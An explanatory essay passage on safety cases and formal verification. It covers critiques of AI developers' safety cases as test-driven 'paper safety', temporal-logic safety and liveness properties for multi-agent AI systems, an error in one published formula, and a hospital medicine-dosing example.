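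A proof can be part of the evidence in a safety case. A safety case for a pacemaker could include the proof of the lower rate limit, clinical evidence that hearts respond to the pulses, records of battery failures and a plan for monitoring patients. It would also have to justify the proof's assumption that the model of the heart is adequate.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have published sketches of them. Feakins and colleagues find that this work departs from established practice. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins, identify hazards, change the design in response, and keep the case up to date until the system goes out of use. AI safety cases focus on the decision to deploy a finished model, and rest mostly on tests having found nothing dangerous.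 An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise a safety case sketch that supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument connecting the two. Such a gap is easy to miss because no program can check a safety case as it checks a proof certificate. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision someone has already made.

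### What engineers specify for AI agents today

Current formal specifications for AI agents are much more modest than "avoid catastrophe". *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) models a system in which a host agent receives a request, divides it into sub-tasks and passes these to other agents or tools. The paper defines 30 properties in temporal logic, 16 for the host agent and 14 for the life cycle of a sub-task.

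One liveness property is that every request eventually receives a response, written AG (request → AF response). Five of the host agent's properties are safety properties:

- The host agent plans sub-tasks only after it has found the agents and tools in its registry.
- It starts a sub-task only if the plan contains it.
- It uses an agent or tool only after validating it.
- It starts a sub-task only when all the sub-tasks it depends on are complete.
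- It replies to the user only after it has started every sub-task.

These rules can prevent faults such as a financial agent investing money before another agent has calculated the risk. But none of the five mentions a person, an injury or a loss. An investment based on a wrong risk calculation still satisfies the rules.

A formula can also fail to match the property it is meant to express. Allegrini and colleagues describe a property that it is "always possible" for the host agent to reach a state in which it replies, but they write it as EF response, which requires only that a reply be possible from the initial state. A system that could later get permanently stuck would satisfy this formula. "Always possible" needs AG EF response, the same form as the requirement that recovery always remain possible.

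Suppose a hospital used such a system to order medicines. The system could validate every tool, carry out the sub-tasks in the right sequence and answer every request, and still order ten times the correct dose. The hospital could also require that no order exceed the maximum dose on an approved list. This is a safety property, and the software can check it before placing each order because it has both the requested dose and the listed maximum. Pharmacologists would have to determine whether the listed doses are safe for patients.
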